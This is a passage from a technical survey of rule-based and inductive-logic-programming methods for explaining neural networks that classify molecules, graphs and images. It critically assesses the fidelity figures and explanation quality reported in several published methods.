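|---|---|---|
| F537 | a hydrogen atom of type 3 with a charge of at least 0.115 | [1,1] |
| F1196 | a carbon atom of type 22 with a charge of at least −0.111 | [1,1] |
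| F610 | a certain kind of six-membered ring, and a positive Ames test | [2,4] |
| F611 | a negative salmonella test and a positive mouse lymphoma test | [4,4] |
| F1657 | a positive mouse lymphoma test and two results from tests for chromosome damage | [4,4] |

Three splits tie for the best score, [4,4] and [1,4]. The first isolates F1657, the second isolates F611, and the third puts the two together. Srinivasan and colleagues print the first in the body of the paper, and describe the structuring as a way to group the test results and separate them from conditions of mixed relevance. But the first split leaves F611, which consists entirely of test results, in the same block as the hydrogen and carbon atoms. Only the third split fits the description.

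The program's shortcut should give another answer. It starts with the highest-ranked feature and keeps adding features as long as the block ranks above the flat rule. Applied literally, this would put F610 in the same block as F611 and F1657, since [2,4] is still higher than [1,4]. This division, arguably the tidiest of the five, would separate all the test results from the two atoms, but the paper's ordering ranks it below isolating F1657.

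Whichever split the program chooses, all five conditions remain, and the explanation grows from 6 atoms to 10. A score that penalised wide intervals in every block would at least pick the sensible split of the train rule. Srinivasan and colleagues instead suggest letting the expert add important combinations to the background knowledge. If short closed cars matter most, a predicate for them can have its own level above all the others.

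### Results on seven datasets

Three of the datasets contain molecules of varied shapes and sizes. They concern mutagenesis (whether a compound causes mutations), carcinogenesis and, in the dataset DssTox, toxicity. The other four, Amine, Choline, Scop and Toxic, compare Alzheimer's drugs that share a template and differ in the groups attached to it. The datasets range from a few hundred examples to a few thousand.

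The researchers divided each dataset into ten parts, trained a network on nine of them and explained its predictions for the tenth, then repeated this until every part had served as the test set. On six of the seven datasets, the networks beat the best earlier results that the paper lists by 1 to 10 percentage points. On the seventh, DssTox, their accuracy was 70%, compared with 73% for the best earlier result.

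The next table gives the average results when neighbours could differ in up to 5 features and in up to 10. The numbers of neighbours and conditions are rounded up.

| Dataset | Neighbours (5 / 10) | Fidelity (5 / 10) | Conditions (5 / 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenesis | 5 / 20 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 1 / 2 |
| Carcinogenesis | 3 / 27 | 0.99 / 0.92 | 1 / 3 |
| DssTox | 19 / 83 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 3 / 4 |
| Amine | 9 / 23 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 2 / 2 |
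| Choline | 14 / 53 | 0.89 / 0.83 | 2 / 3 |
| Scop | 8 / 26 | 0.89 / 0.86 | 2 / 2 |
| Toxic | 12 / 42 | 0.94 / 0.90 | 2 / 3 |

Fidelity in the small neighbourhood ranges from 0.87 to 0.99. Widening the neighbourhood lowers fidelity by 0.01 to 0.07 on all seven datasets and lengthens the explanations on five of them. This is expected, since more neighbours put more constraints on the rule. The carcinogenesis network classified only 68% of molecules correctly, but its explanations had a fidelity of 0.99 because fidelity measures agreement with the network's predictions, not with the true classes.

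These figures are less impressive than they look because, by the paper's description, the program scores an explanation on the same training neighbours it used to find it. The carcinogenesis explanations had to match the network on about three neighbours, which can fall into two classes in only eight ways. A search over hundreds of active features and tens of thousands of pairs will often find something that fits three cases by luck. It would be better to test the rule on neighbours held back from the search, but with only three to nineteen neighbours, there are few to hold back.

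A related worry is that a molecule's neighbours might all belong to one class, so any broad rule would match them. Srinivasan and colleagues respond by reporting the average ratio of positive to negative neighbours, which was 0.77 for mutagenesis in the small neighbourhood, not far from balanced. They add that a difference of five features can mean five different chemical structures, so the neighbours need not be near-copies of the molecule. However, the average ratio could look balanced even if half the molecules had only positive neighbours and the other half only negative ones.

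In the larger neighbourhood on DssTox, there were 0.13 positive neighbours for each negative one, so always answering "negative" would match the network on roughly 88% of them. The explanations matched it on 85%. They had a harder task, since each had to give the explained molecule its own class, but a fidelity of 0.85 is still no evidence that they captured much of what the network does.

The second experiment measured how often King's ranking changed the choice of explanation. Srinivasan and colleagues report this only for the small neighbourhood. The table shows it next to the share of explanations that were structured.

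| Dataset | Levels in the ranking | Ranking changed the choice | Structured (5 / 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenesis | 5 | 0.82 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| Carcinogenesis | 4 | 0.77 | 0.02 / 0.36 |
| DssTox | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Amine | 2 | 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Choline | 2 | 0.27 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Scop | 2 | 0.27 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Toxic | 2 | 0.24 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

The result for DssTox had to be zero, because all its predicates are at the same level. The researchers conjecture that the ranking matters more when it has more levels. (They count four levels for mutagenesis, although they list five.) The results fit this conjecture, but the datasets also differ in the kinds of molecules they contain and in how many features the networks use, so seven datasets are not enough to confirm it.

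The two right-hand columns matter most for the question of grouping. In the small neighbourhood, the ranking changed 82% of the mutagenesis explanations, but essentially none of the chosen explanations was structured, so the ranking was almost always choosing between flat rules. This is mostly because a split needs at least three conditions, and most of the explanations had only one or two. Splitting two conditions puts one in each block, which merely renames them. Structured explanations became common only for carcinogenesis in the larger neighbourhood, where they made up 36%, the rules averaged about three conditions, and the ranking had four levels.

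The experiments show that a program can find short rules that fit a network's predictions on a few similar molecules, and that an expert's ranking can break ties between them. They give much less support to invented concepts, which the program rarely had reason to use. No one tested whether the concepts help a reader. King correctly identified the class of the carcinogenesis example after seeing the explanation, but this was one expert judging one molecule, with no flat explanation for comparison. Srinivasan and colleagues say that using an expert's preferences does not guarantee that the expert will understand the result, and they leave a controlled comparison to future work.

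### Later methods

*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) also uses ILP to explain trained networks, both locally and globally. The networks predict which recipes people prefer, and the explanations are sets of conditions with penalties attached. The method takes the opposite approach to neighbours, sampling new cases and running the network on each one, so it doesn't need the original training data. This removes the shortage of neighbours, but sampling is easier with lists of ingredients than with molecules. The ILP system's running time grows exponentially with the size of the dataset, so the method first compresses the features with principal component analysis.

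A program can sample molecules if it keeps to chemically valid ones. *MPGE* (2026) describes a method that edits fragments of a molecule, restricts the search to valid candidates, and looks for what supports the network's prediction, what would change it, and what could change without affecting it. The method for deep relational machines addresses only what supports the prediction. Srinivasan and colleagues wanted to add "what if" questions, because causal explanations require them, but they did not know how well their networks would perform on inputs unlike the training data.

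Other researchers avoid the problem of fidelity by using rules to make the prediction. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) presents *SymGraph*, which classifies molecules with rules about small pieces of their structure. In data on which compounds pass from the blood into the brain, one of its predicates requires one oxygen atom in a certain position and at least two carbon–carbon bonds around it. This predicate is an intermediate concept, but its name, `p1`, doesn't describe it.

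In *HyDI*, Flügel and Mossakowski (2026) replace only part of a neural network with learned rules. Their system sorts molecules into the 1,808 classes of a chemical hierarchy, from broad ones such as "organic molecular entity" to narrow ones such as "pyrazoles". The network handles the broad classes. For each of the 825 classes at the bottom, the system uses either the network or a learned rule, whichever did better on validation data, with ties going to the rule. It uses rules for 314 of these classes. To learn a rule, the ILP system compares members of the class with its closest relatives, such as primary alcohols with other alcohols. These relatives serve much the same purpose as the neighbours do for deep relational machines.

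The rule for pyrazoles requires two nitrogen atoms joined by an aromatic bond. This condition would be far too broad on its own, but the rule applies only to molecules that already belong to the parent class, the diazoles. The system's explanation is therefore, in effect, "a diazole in which two nitrogen atoms share an aromatic bond", and for a particular molecule it highlights those atoms. "Diazole" serves as an intermediate concept that chemists had already named. Because the neural network classifies molecules as diazoles, the system labels the diazole condition "not verified" when it explains a single molecule.

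## Explaining graph neural networks with relational features

A deep relational machine can use only the features that somebody defined for it. The usual neural network for molecules, a graph neural network, instead works directly on the graph of atoms and bonds. Each atom starts with a vector of numbers that records its element and perhaps other properties. Each layer combines the vectors of an atom's bonded neighbours, for example by averaging them, and uses the result to update the atom's own vector. After one layer, an atom's vector depends on its neighbours, after two layers also on its neighbours' neighbours, and so on. The network then averages or adds up the vectors of all the atoms, and a final layer converts the result into a class.

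The vectors inside the network have no definitions that a reader can look up, so an explanation of the whole network needs concepts from elsewhere. Some researchers compose these concepts from background knowledge, while others extract them from the graphs that the network classifies.

### A network in which every node has a definition

Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) describe the compositional relational machine, a neural network in which every node has a relational feature, whereas only the inputs do in a deep relational machine. The inputs are simple features, and the nodes above them have features composed from simpler ones.

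A feature is simple if its conditions have only one end point, which is a condition that doesn't pass a variable on to another. In "has a short car", `has_car(X, Y)` introduces the car Y and `short(Y)` tests it, so `short(Y)` is the only end point. "Has a short closed car" is not simple because it has two end points, `short(Y)` and `closed(Y)`.

Two operators build all the other features. One joins two features by putting their conditions into a single rule and keeping their variables separate. The other adds the condition that two variables stand for the same thing. "Has a short closed car" takes one use of each (`p` stands for whatever feature the rule defines):

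```
1. p(X) ← has_car(X, A), short(A)
2. p(X) ← has_car(X, B), closed(B)
3. p(X) ← has_car(X, A), short(A), has_car(X, B), closed(B)
4. p(X) ← has_car(X, A), short(A), has_car(X, B), closed(B), A = B
```

Line 3 joins lines 1 and 2, and line 4 requires the two cars to be the same. Line 3 is also the rule that the shared-variable error produces. Here line 3 has its own node, so a reader can see where that requirement is added.

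Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the two operators can produce an equivalent of every feature the given vocabulary allows, and that all the joins can come before all the equalities. They point out that the rules in their earlier work on deep relational machines only join features. Such a rule cannot require one car to be both short and closed unless the network already has that feature as an input.

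Each node also does some arithmetic, and its feature acts as a gate:

output of node i = fᵢ × g(weighted sum of the outputs of the nodes below it)

Here fᵢ is 1 if the object has the node's feature and 0 if it doesn't, and g is an ordinary activation function. Input nodes output fᵢ. Suppose the connections from lines 1 and 2 to line 3 have weights 0.6 and 0.5, and the connection from line 3 to line 4 has weight 0.8. For a train with a short closed car, node 3 outputs 1.1 and node 4 outputs 0.88. For a train with a short open car and a long closed one, node 3 still outputs 1.1, but node 4 outputs 0 because f₄ is 0.

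To explain a prediction, the program takes the output node with the largest value and traces its connections back to the inputs. If that node is line 4, the explanation graph has line 4 at the top, line 3 below it, and lines 1 and 2 at the bottom. Each step up only adds conditions, so if the top feature is true of the train, every feature in the graph is true of it too.

A reader can check the definition of every concept in this explanation against the train. However, written out in full, the four lines contain 17 atoms, compared with 4 for the flat rule about short closed cars. The intermediate concepts also depend partly on chance, because the program joins randomly chosen features, up to three levels deep. It keeps the combinations that hold for at least 10 training examples, at least half of them in the target class, and gradient descent then sets the weights. The procedure does not favour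 concepts that a person would find natural.

### The same class for different reasons

To explain a black box, Srinivasan and colleagues train the machine on the black box's predictions instead of the true classes. Both models then classify each new object, and the user gets the machine's explanation graph only if their predictions match. This prevents the machine from explaining a class that the black box did not predict, but it does not guarantee that the two models reached the same class in the same way.

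The paper therefore uses two measures. Predictive fidelity is ordinary fidelity, and explanatory fidelity is the share of cases in which the machine also gives the right reasons. Measuring explanatory fidelity requires a list of acceptable reasons for each class, so it is possible only where the right reasons are already known.

That is the case for trains and for a chess problem, which involves spotting illegal positions with a white king, a white rook and a black king when it is White's turn. The acceptable reasons for calling a position illegal are that the rook and the black king share a file, they share a rank, the white king and the rook are on the same square, or the two kings are adjacent. In both experiments, the "black box" was a correct classifier whose rule the researchers knew. The machine was tested on 300 trains and 10,000 chess positions.

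| Measure | Trains | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive fidelity | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Predictive baseline | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Explanatory fidelity | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Explanatory baseline | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The predictive baseline always guesses the more common class, and the explanatory one picks a feature at random from those true of the object.

High explanatory scores are easier to achieve than they look. There are no acceptable reasons for "westbound" or "legal", so an explanation of either passes if it contains none of the reasons for the opposite class. Such an explanation almost always passes, because an explanation graph contains only features that are true of the object, and no westbound train has a short closed car. About two-thirds of the chess positions are legal, so their explanations almost always pass, which would also explain the baseline of 0.7. If they all pass, an overall score of 0.9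 means the machine gave an acceptable reason for roughly 70% of the illegal positions. Because the published score is rounded, the true share could be between about 55% and 85%.

The test is also lenient for illegal positions and eastbound trains, because an acceptable reason may appear anywhere in the graph, alongside conditions unrelated to the class.

Srinivasan and colleagues found 19 kinds of faulty explanation in the chess data. Many tested whether two pieces were on the same file or rank, when the correct test was whether the files or ranks were adjacent. The background knowledge counts a file as adjacent to itself, so these explanations were too narrow but not false. Others were wrong. The machine still matched the classifier on essentially every position.

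With real data, only predictive fidelity is available. The researchers used ten datasets from the US National Cancer Institute, each with about 3,000 compounds on average, which record how well the compounds inhibit the growth of cancer cells. The black box was a graph neural network that had access to almost 100 chemical relations. The machine agreed with it on 81% of test molecules on average, compared with 66% for always guessing the network's more common class. Two datasets distort this comparison:

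| Data | Machine | Always the common class |
|---|---|---|
| DLD_1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| DMS_114 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Average of the other eight | 0.79 | 0.59 |

On DLD_1, the network put essentially every molecule in one class, so there was no decision to explain, and the machine's predictions still differed from the network's 10% of the time. On the other eight datasets, the machine clearly learned something about the network, but about one molecule in five would get no explanation, and no one knows how often the remaining explanations correctly describe how the network reached its prediction.

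The paper suggests reducing the gaps by training several machines and using any whose prediction matches the black box's. On one dataset, this raised the score from 0.75 with one machine to 0.85 with three. But with two classes, at least one of three coin tosses would match the black box 87.5% of the time, so this kind of score is little evidence of whether the explanations are faithful.

Another option is to use the machines as the classifier instead of the black box. When Srinivasan and colleagues trained the machines on the true classes and took a vote among three of them, average accuracy was about 65%, compared with 70% for the graph network. On these data, then, a classifier with defined concepts throughout would be about five percentage points less accurate, but nobody would need to ask whether its explanations were faithful to some other model.

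### Concepts as clusters of subgraphs

A compositional relational machine cannot use a chemical group that the background knowledge leaves out. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, look for the concepts in the data instead. Their program, GLGExplainer, works as follows:

1. An existing local explainer, PGExplainer, scores the edges of each graph by how much they matter to the network's prediction. The edges above a threshold form one or more connected pieces.
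2. A second graph neural network turns each piece into a vector of ten numbers and assigns it to the nearest of a few learned points, called prototypes. The pieces assigned to one prototype form a concept.
3. A small logic network learns a Boolean formula for each class, which states which concepts must be present or absent. Its training target is the prediction of the network under explanation.
4. For each concept, the reader gets a drawing of the piece closest to the prototype.

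The program learns the clusters and the formulas together, so it can put pieces in the same cluster because they predict the same class, even if they don't look alike.

On Mutagenicity, a dataset of 4,337 molecules, the program used two concepts. The drawing for P1 shows a nitro group, a nitrogen atom with two oxygens, which chemists already associate with mutations. P0 covers everything else. The published formulas are:

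mutagenic ⇔ P1 ∨ (P0 ∧ P1)

not mutagenic ⇔ P0

Azzolin and colleagues left out the negations to make the formulas easier to read, so any concept that a clause does not mention must be absent. The second formula in full is "P0 and not P1". Someone who took the shortened version, "P0", literally would call a molecule with both concepts harmless, although the first formula classes it as mutagenic. With the negations restored, the first formula reduces to P1 alone, so the explanation is in effect that a molecule is mutagenic if it contains a nitro group.

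Azzolin and colleagues report a test fidelity of 81% on Mutagenicity and 96% on BAMultiShapes, an artificial dataset of 1,000 graphs. Each graph may contain any of three small patterns of nodes and edges, called a house, a wheel and a grid. Graphs with exactly two of these patterns belong to class 1, and the rest belong to class 0.

This dataset also produced the best evidence that the program explains the network and not just the data. The formula for class 1 wrongly included graphs with all three patterns, and the network made the same mistake on every such graph in the training set.

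The last step is the weak point because readers cannot check by hand whether P1 holds. Strictly, P1 means that PGExplainer selects a piece of the molecule and the second network places it near a certain prototype. Readers have only the drawing and must guess which other pieces count as the same concept.

In *GRAPHTRAIL*, Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues (2024) took the drawings literally and counted a concept as present whenever the drawn subgraph occurred in the graph. Fidelity fell from 0.62 to 0.53 on Mutagenicity and from 0.48 to zero on BAMultiShapes. When they sampled members of the clusters, they found many different structures, in one case four kinds among five samples. Azzolin and colleagues had reported perfectly uniform clusters on Mutagenicity.

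Even before the substitution, the figures were 0.62 and 0.48, far below the original 0.81 and 0.96. For Mutagenicity, Armgaan and colleagues suspect a leak, because the public PGExplainer code trained only on graphs that contained the chemical groups known to matter, which would steer the explanations towards those groups. They could not reproduce the local explanations for the other data either. They were promoting a rival method and used different network architectures, but a later group obtained similarly low figures, 62% and 57.5%.

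### Starting from what the network can distinguish

Armgaan and colleagues' GraphTrail does not need a local explainer. It uses computation trees as candidate concepts. An atom's computation tree has the atom at the top, its neighbours below it, their neighbours below them, and so on for as many levels as the network has layers. A graph neural network must give two atoms with the same tree the same vector. A molecule with n atoms therefore has at most n candidate concepts, whereas it could have up to 2ⁿ subgraphs.

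GraphTrail ranks the trees by Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Here it is the average change in the network's performance when one tree's contribution joins those of a random set of others. An evolutionary search then looks for a Boolean formula over the top-ranked trees that minimises

number of disagreements with the network + α × size of the formula

so α sets the price of length in terms of fidelity. The ranking matters a lot. With trees chosen at random, fidelity on BAMultiShapes was 0.54 instead of 0.86.

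The ranking measures performance against the true classes, which seems at odds with the purpose of the method. A tree that causes the network to misclassify examples gets a low value and may not appear in the formula, but a reader looking for faults in the network would want to see it.

The formulas reached a fidelity of 0.87 on BAMultiShapes and 0.72 on Mutagenicity. On Mutagenicity, GraphTrail recovered four of eight chemical groups that experts use to recognise mutagens, and parts of two more.

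A computation tree is an exact definition, but few people could read one. GraphTrail therefore shows the most common subgraph that produces the tree, which brings back the problem of example subgraphs. An atom in a ring of three identical atoms has the same tree as an atom in a ring of six, because every atom in either ring has two neighbours of the same kind. A drawing of the larger ring would suggest that the network responds to six-membered rings, but the network cannot distinguish these from three-membered rings. Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between readable concepts and faithful ones, and also note that their formulas, like those of GLGExplainer, cannot express how many times a concept occurs.

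### Turning examples into definitions

Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogicXGNN*, argue that researchers should measure fidelity on what the reader sees, which they call data-grounded fidelity. They calculate it by applying the class formulas to new graphs using only the drawn subgraphs or written definitions. A case counts as wrong if no class formula holds or if more than one does, and cases from the rarer class carry extra weight.

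The table gives percentages from tests on one common type of graph neural network. For the two older methods, the first figure is fidelity with the internal concepts and the second is data-grounded fidelity. BBBP records which molecules pass from the blood into the brain, NCI1 records activity against cancer, and IMDB contains networks of actors who appeared together.

| Data | GLGExplainer | GraphTrail | LogicXGNN (grounded) |
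|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 57.5 / 31.1 | 84.7 / 79.8 | 82.7 |
| BBBP | 52.5 / no rules | 97.2 / 50.0 | 85.3 |
| Mutagenicity | 62.2 / 39.0 | 73.9 / 65.9 | 81.4 |
| NCI1 | 58.1 / 9.6 | 68.7 / 60.0 | 73.8 |
| IMDB | 53.5 / 0.0 | 66.7 / 35.4 | 74.2 |

On BBBP, GraphTrail's internal formula matched the network on 97% of molecules, but a reader who applied the formula using the subgraphs it drew would score only 50%, averaged over the two classes. None of the subgraphs was chemically valid and no molecule contained them, so the reader would put every molecule in the same class, getting all of one class right and none of the other.

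Geng and colleagues traced the invalid drawings to a programming mistake. The code matches atom types to positions by their order in two lists, but the orders can differ. A comment in the code labels this step "Incorrect". Part of GraphTrail's loss is therefore due to this bug, and a corrected version might do better.

LogicXGNN, their own method, tries to give each concept a definition. It has four steps:

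1. For every node in the training graphs, record the shape of its neighbourhood, ignoring what kinds of nodes are in it.
2. Train a decision tree to reproduce the network's classes from its final vectors. The tree picks out a few informative numbers and a threshold for each. Every node then gets a string of ones and zeros, depending on which thresholds its own vector reaches. A concept is a combination of a shape and such a string.
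3. Train another decision tree to predict the network's class from which concepts a graph contains. Its branches become the rules.
4. For concepts with the same shape but different strings, train further decision trees to tell them apart by the kinds of nodes at each position. These trees provide the definitions.

In the paper's small example, five graphs give six concepts, and the rule for class 1 uses just one of them, a node with exactly two edges. In the notation used for trains, the explanation is:

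`class_1(G) ← has_node(G, V), degree(V, 2)`

Anyone can check this rule by counting edges. Definitions from real data are harder to follow. For BBBP, a concept called `p36` covers a neighbourhood of a certain shape and has two alternative definitions. One requires a single oxygen atom at a particular position and at least one carbon–oxygen bond among four particular bonds. The other requires no oxygen at that position, at least two carbon–oxygen bonds among the four, and no carbon–nitrogen bonds. A chemist could test a molecule against these definitions, and LogicXGNN also draws the five most common examples of the concept, but it is still hard to say what `p36` is.

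The definitions only approximate the thresholds on the network's vectors, but data-grounded fidelity accounts for any errors this causes. In the comparison, Geng and colleagues report the best result over several tree depths, which may slightly overstate their method's performance. The method also does less well on some larger datasets, with a fidelity of 87% on Reddit discussions but only about 60% on networks of Twitch users. The older methods didn't finish on either dataset within 12 hours.

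The size of the explanations is also a problem. On BAMultiShapes, LogicXGNN recovered the complete rule about houses, wheels and grids only with a tree ten tests deep, which can have up to 1,024 branches. The concepts have numbers as high as 280, and the researchers had to work out themselves that `p52` and `p55` together meant a house and a wheel.

They present the recovery of this rule as a success, but it is weak evidence about the network, which classified only about 80% of the graphs correctly. A perfect statement of the true rule would agree with the network on about 80% of graphs, close to the 83% that LogicXGNN achieved, so the explanation may describe the data better than it describes the network. The three-pattern mistake that GLGExplainer found is more informative, because that explanation departed from the true rule in the same way as the network.

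Other methods write the definitions in logic from the start. *Utilizing Description Logics for Global Explanations of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (2024) uses nested expressions for graphs with several types of node. A train with a short closed car would be:

`Train ⊓ ∃has_car.(Short ⊓ Closed)`

The symbol ⊓ means "and", and ∃ means "there is". The brackets apply both properties to the same car, so the shared-variable error cannot go unnoticed. The method scores an expression either by its fidelity on separate validation data or by building several graphs that fit the expression and combining the network's scores for them. The constructed graphs test whether the concept is enough for the network to predict the class, though they may look quite unlike real data.

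*Logical Distillation of Graph Neural Networks* (Pluska, Welke and colleagues, 2024) converts a network into a decision tree whose tests are logical statements that can include counts, such as "has at least three neighbours of this kind". GraphTrail's formulas cannot express such counts. The trees were about as accurate as the networks, and more accurate when the logic could express the true rule. Greater accuracy is useful if the tree replaces the network, but it is a warning sign if the tree is meant to explain the network, because the tree can be more accurate only by disagreeing with the network on some inputs.

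### Using ILP to check what a network has learned

An expert may want to know only whether the network relies on the features that ought to matter, not how it classifies everything. Finzel, Saranti and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Explanations for Conceptual Validation of Graph Neural Networks*, use ILP to answer this question. They test on simple pictures with up to four coloured shapes, where the task is to decide whether a picture is symmetrical about a vertical axis. Each shape becomes a node, and the edges represent relations such as "left of".

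The method assumes that a relevance explainer has scored every node and edge by its importance to the network's prediction. It takes every possible subgraph of each graph, adds up the scores within it, and labels it "more relevant" or "less relevant" using a chosen threshold. An ILP system then uses the more relevant subgraphs as positive examples and the less relevant ones as negative examples to learn rules that describe what the relevant subgraphs have in common.

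The rules don't predict whether a picture is symmetrical, so they are not a surrogate. Symmetrical and asymmetrical pictures can both contribute to the relevant group, since a level line between two matching shapes is evidence for symmetry and a slanting one is evidence against it. An expert compares the learned rules with rules based on human expectations. A rule about pairs of shapes at the same height would be reassuring, while one about the colour red would suggest that the training pictures were unrepresentative.

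Because the rules use predicates such as "left of", a reader can check what each rule means. The rules still depend on the relevance scores and the threshold. For example, adding up scores favours large subgraphs, and Finzel and colleagues say that scores from a real explainer would need normalising first.

In their experiments, the researchers assigned the scores by hand instead of taking them from a real explainer. They based the scores on what a person would expect a good network to rely on, giving more relevance to level edges in symmetrical pictures and to slanting edges in asymmetrical ones. According to the abstract, the extracted concepts represent what a graph neural network has learned. The experiments cannot show this, because they test only whether ILP recovers a pattern that the researchers put into the scores.

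## Explaining image classifiers through object parts and their positions

A molecule's atoms and bonds are part of the input, so a learner can state conditions about them directly. An image is only a grid of coloured pixels, so a program has to find parts such as handles and spouts before anyone can write a rule about them. If the rule is meant to explain a neural network, these parts should also be ones the network responds to.

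This line of work explains convolutional neural networks. Each convolutional layer has filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image and respond strongly wherever a certain pattern occurs. Early filters respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones respond to whole parts such as eyes. A filter's responses form a coarse map of the image, and the last layers use all these maps to predict the image's class.

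### What a heatmap leaves out

The usual explanation of an image classifier is a heatmap, which colours each pixel by how much it contributed to the result. Suppose one network classifies a picture as a teapot if it has a handle and a spout anywhere, and another does so only if the spout is to the right of the handle. For a teapot with its spout on the right, both heatmaps may highlight the handle and the spout in the same way. A reader can't tell from them which network requires the spout to be on the right, because a heatmap has one number for each pixel and "right of" is a relation between two parts.

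Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, list other things that a heatmap cannot express. Highlighting an eye doesn't show whether the classifier responded to tightened lids (a sign of pain) or wide-open ones (a sign of fright). Highlighting windows doesn't distinguish a tower, where they are above one another, from a bungalow, where they are side by side. A logical rule can express these differences if a program can work out from the image which conditions hold.

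### Learning a rule from altered pictures

In *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers with ILP*, Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2018) presented LIME-Aleph, which combines LIME's idea of examining a classifier around a single input with the ILP system Aleph. Aleph picks a positive example and looks for a rule that covers it and many other positive examples but few negative ones. It then sets aside the examples the rule covers and starts again with another positive example.

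In the first test, a program drew stylised stone graves, and a hidden rule rather than a trained classifier labelled each one as iron age or viking age. In the harder version, a grave has a row of five stones and belongs to the iron age if three neighbouring stones increase in size from left to right. To explain one grave's label, Aleph received that grave, nine other iron age graves and ten viking ones. Each grave had a weight of 1/(1 + d)², where d is the distance between its image and that of the explained grave, so similar graves counted most.

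Rabold (2024), in *Relational Explanations for Visual Domains*, gives the result for a grave whose stones are, in order, medium, smallest, smallest, small and largest. Aleph found two rules. One matches part of the hidden rule exactly, but it requires the second, third and fourth stones to increase in size, so it doesn't apply to this grave. The other rule applies because it requires only that the fourth and fifth stones are both larger than the third. It would also accept this grave with its last two stones swapped, though the hidden rule puts that arrangement in the viking age.

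The 2019 version explained real networks. The pictures were grids of 8 by 8 tiles with a few coloured blocks on a red background. The method works in four steps:

1. Use LIME to find the few tiles that matter most to the network's output, for or against the class.
2. Record the colour of each of these tiles and the relations between them, such as "left of" or "directly on".
3. For each relation, swap the two tiles in the picture and run the network on the result.
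4. Give Aleph a description of every picture, labelled with the network's output.

One network had learned to recognise pictures with a green block to the left of a blue one. With three tiles, LIME-Aleph recovered this concept exactly:

`concept(A) ← contains(A, B), green(B), contains(A, C), blue(C), left_of(B, C)`

It did less well on towers, which have a blue block at the bottom and a green and a cyan block above it in either order. With three tiles, the rule required only that the cyan block be on top of something. With four, it required the cyan block to be somewhere above the blue one. Rabold suggests reading the two rules together, but a stack with green at the bottom, blue in the middle and cyan on top satisfies both and is not a tower. A likely reason for the weak rules is that Aleph had too few examples. Three tiles make only three pairs, so swapping one pair at a time gives at most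 three new pictures.

Rabold judges these rules by comparing them with the known concepts and reports fidelity only for the later methods. Swapping also depends on the grid's equal-sized tiles, because exchanging an ear and a nose in a photograph leaves holes.

### Finding named parts inside the network

The 2021 method looks inside the network, so it doesn't need altered pictures. It was tested on the Picasso dataset, which contains faces with the eyes, nose and mouth either in their normal places or shuffled among those places. Rabold and colleagues trained three common types of network (AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50) to tell normal faces from shuffled ones, and all three were right more than 99% of the time.

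The researchers then trained a small detector for each kind of part, using about 450 faces with the parts marked. In its simplest form, the detector takes the responses a₁ to aₙ of a layer's n filters at one position in the image and marks the position as "nose" if

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ > t

Training sets the weights w and the threshold t but leaves the network unchanged. The weights varied between training runs, so the researchers averaged them over 15 runs.

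Next, a program takes the largest patch that each detector marks (the two largest for eyes) and records its centre. Comparing centres gives the relations. For example, one part is above another if its centre is higher and the sideways distance isn't too large compared with the vertical one. Aleph then learns from 100 faces, 50 from each class as the network sees it, chosen because the network was least certain about them. For VGG16 it found a single rule:

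`face(F) ← contains(F, A), isa(A, nose), contains(F, B), isa(B, mouth), top_of(A, B), contains(F, C), top_of(C, A)`

In words, a picture shows a normal face if the nose is above the mouth and something is above the nose. The unnamed part can only be an eye. Aleph found the same rule for ResNeXt-50 and a slightly different one for AlexNet. On 1,998 test faces, which included the 100 used for learning, fidelity was 99.60% for VGG16, 99.75% for ResNeXt-50 and 99.05% for AlexNet.

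These scores are less informative than they look. Every picture has the same four parts in the same four places, and the VGG16 rule holds only when all of them are where they belong. The rule therefore fully describes how the researchers built the dataset. Because the networks were almost always right, anyone who could locate the parts could have written this rule without examining a network and reached a fidelity above 99%. The detectors show that a network's layers contain information about noses, but not that the network uses it to decide. Nobody tested the rules on readers, and Rabold and colleagues call for a user study.

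### CoReX and the teapot

A predefined list of parts limits the explanation to parts that somebody thought of. *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) presents CoReX, which instead treats each filter in the network's last convolutional layer as one concept and measures how much that filter contributes to a particular prediction.

This measure, relevance, starts as the network's output score and flows backwards through the layers. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

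Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to neuron j in the next layer, and Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j. If a neuron with relevance 0.8 has two inputs that contributed 3 and 1, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. The relevance of the pixels adds up to the output score. Passing relevance through only one filter produces a heatmap for that filter.

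The paper's main example uses 161 photographs of teapots and 170 of vases, classified by VGG16. The target class is "teapot" and the contrasting class is "vase". For a teapot with its spout on the right, CoReX proceeds as follows:

1. It computes a heatmap for each of the 512 filters. Suppose that one lights up on the handle and another on the spout.
2. It discards filters whose relevance is below a threshold. For these photographs, this removed 14 filters.
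3. It draws a polygon around the area that each remaining filter highlights.
4. It compares the polygons and records relations such as "right of", "above", "touches" and "close to".
5. After doing the same for every photograph, it gives the relations to Aleph. The positive examples are the photographs that the network classifies as teapots, and the negative ones are those it classifies as vases.

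A rule from this process looks like this:

`teapot(A) ← right_of(A, pos(A, spout), pos(A, handle))`

The term `pos` means that the part has positive relevance, so it counts in favour of "teapot". In plain English, the rule is "this is a teapot and not a vase, because the spout is right of the handle". It doesn't cover teapots that face the other way, so a full explanation needs several rules.

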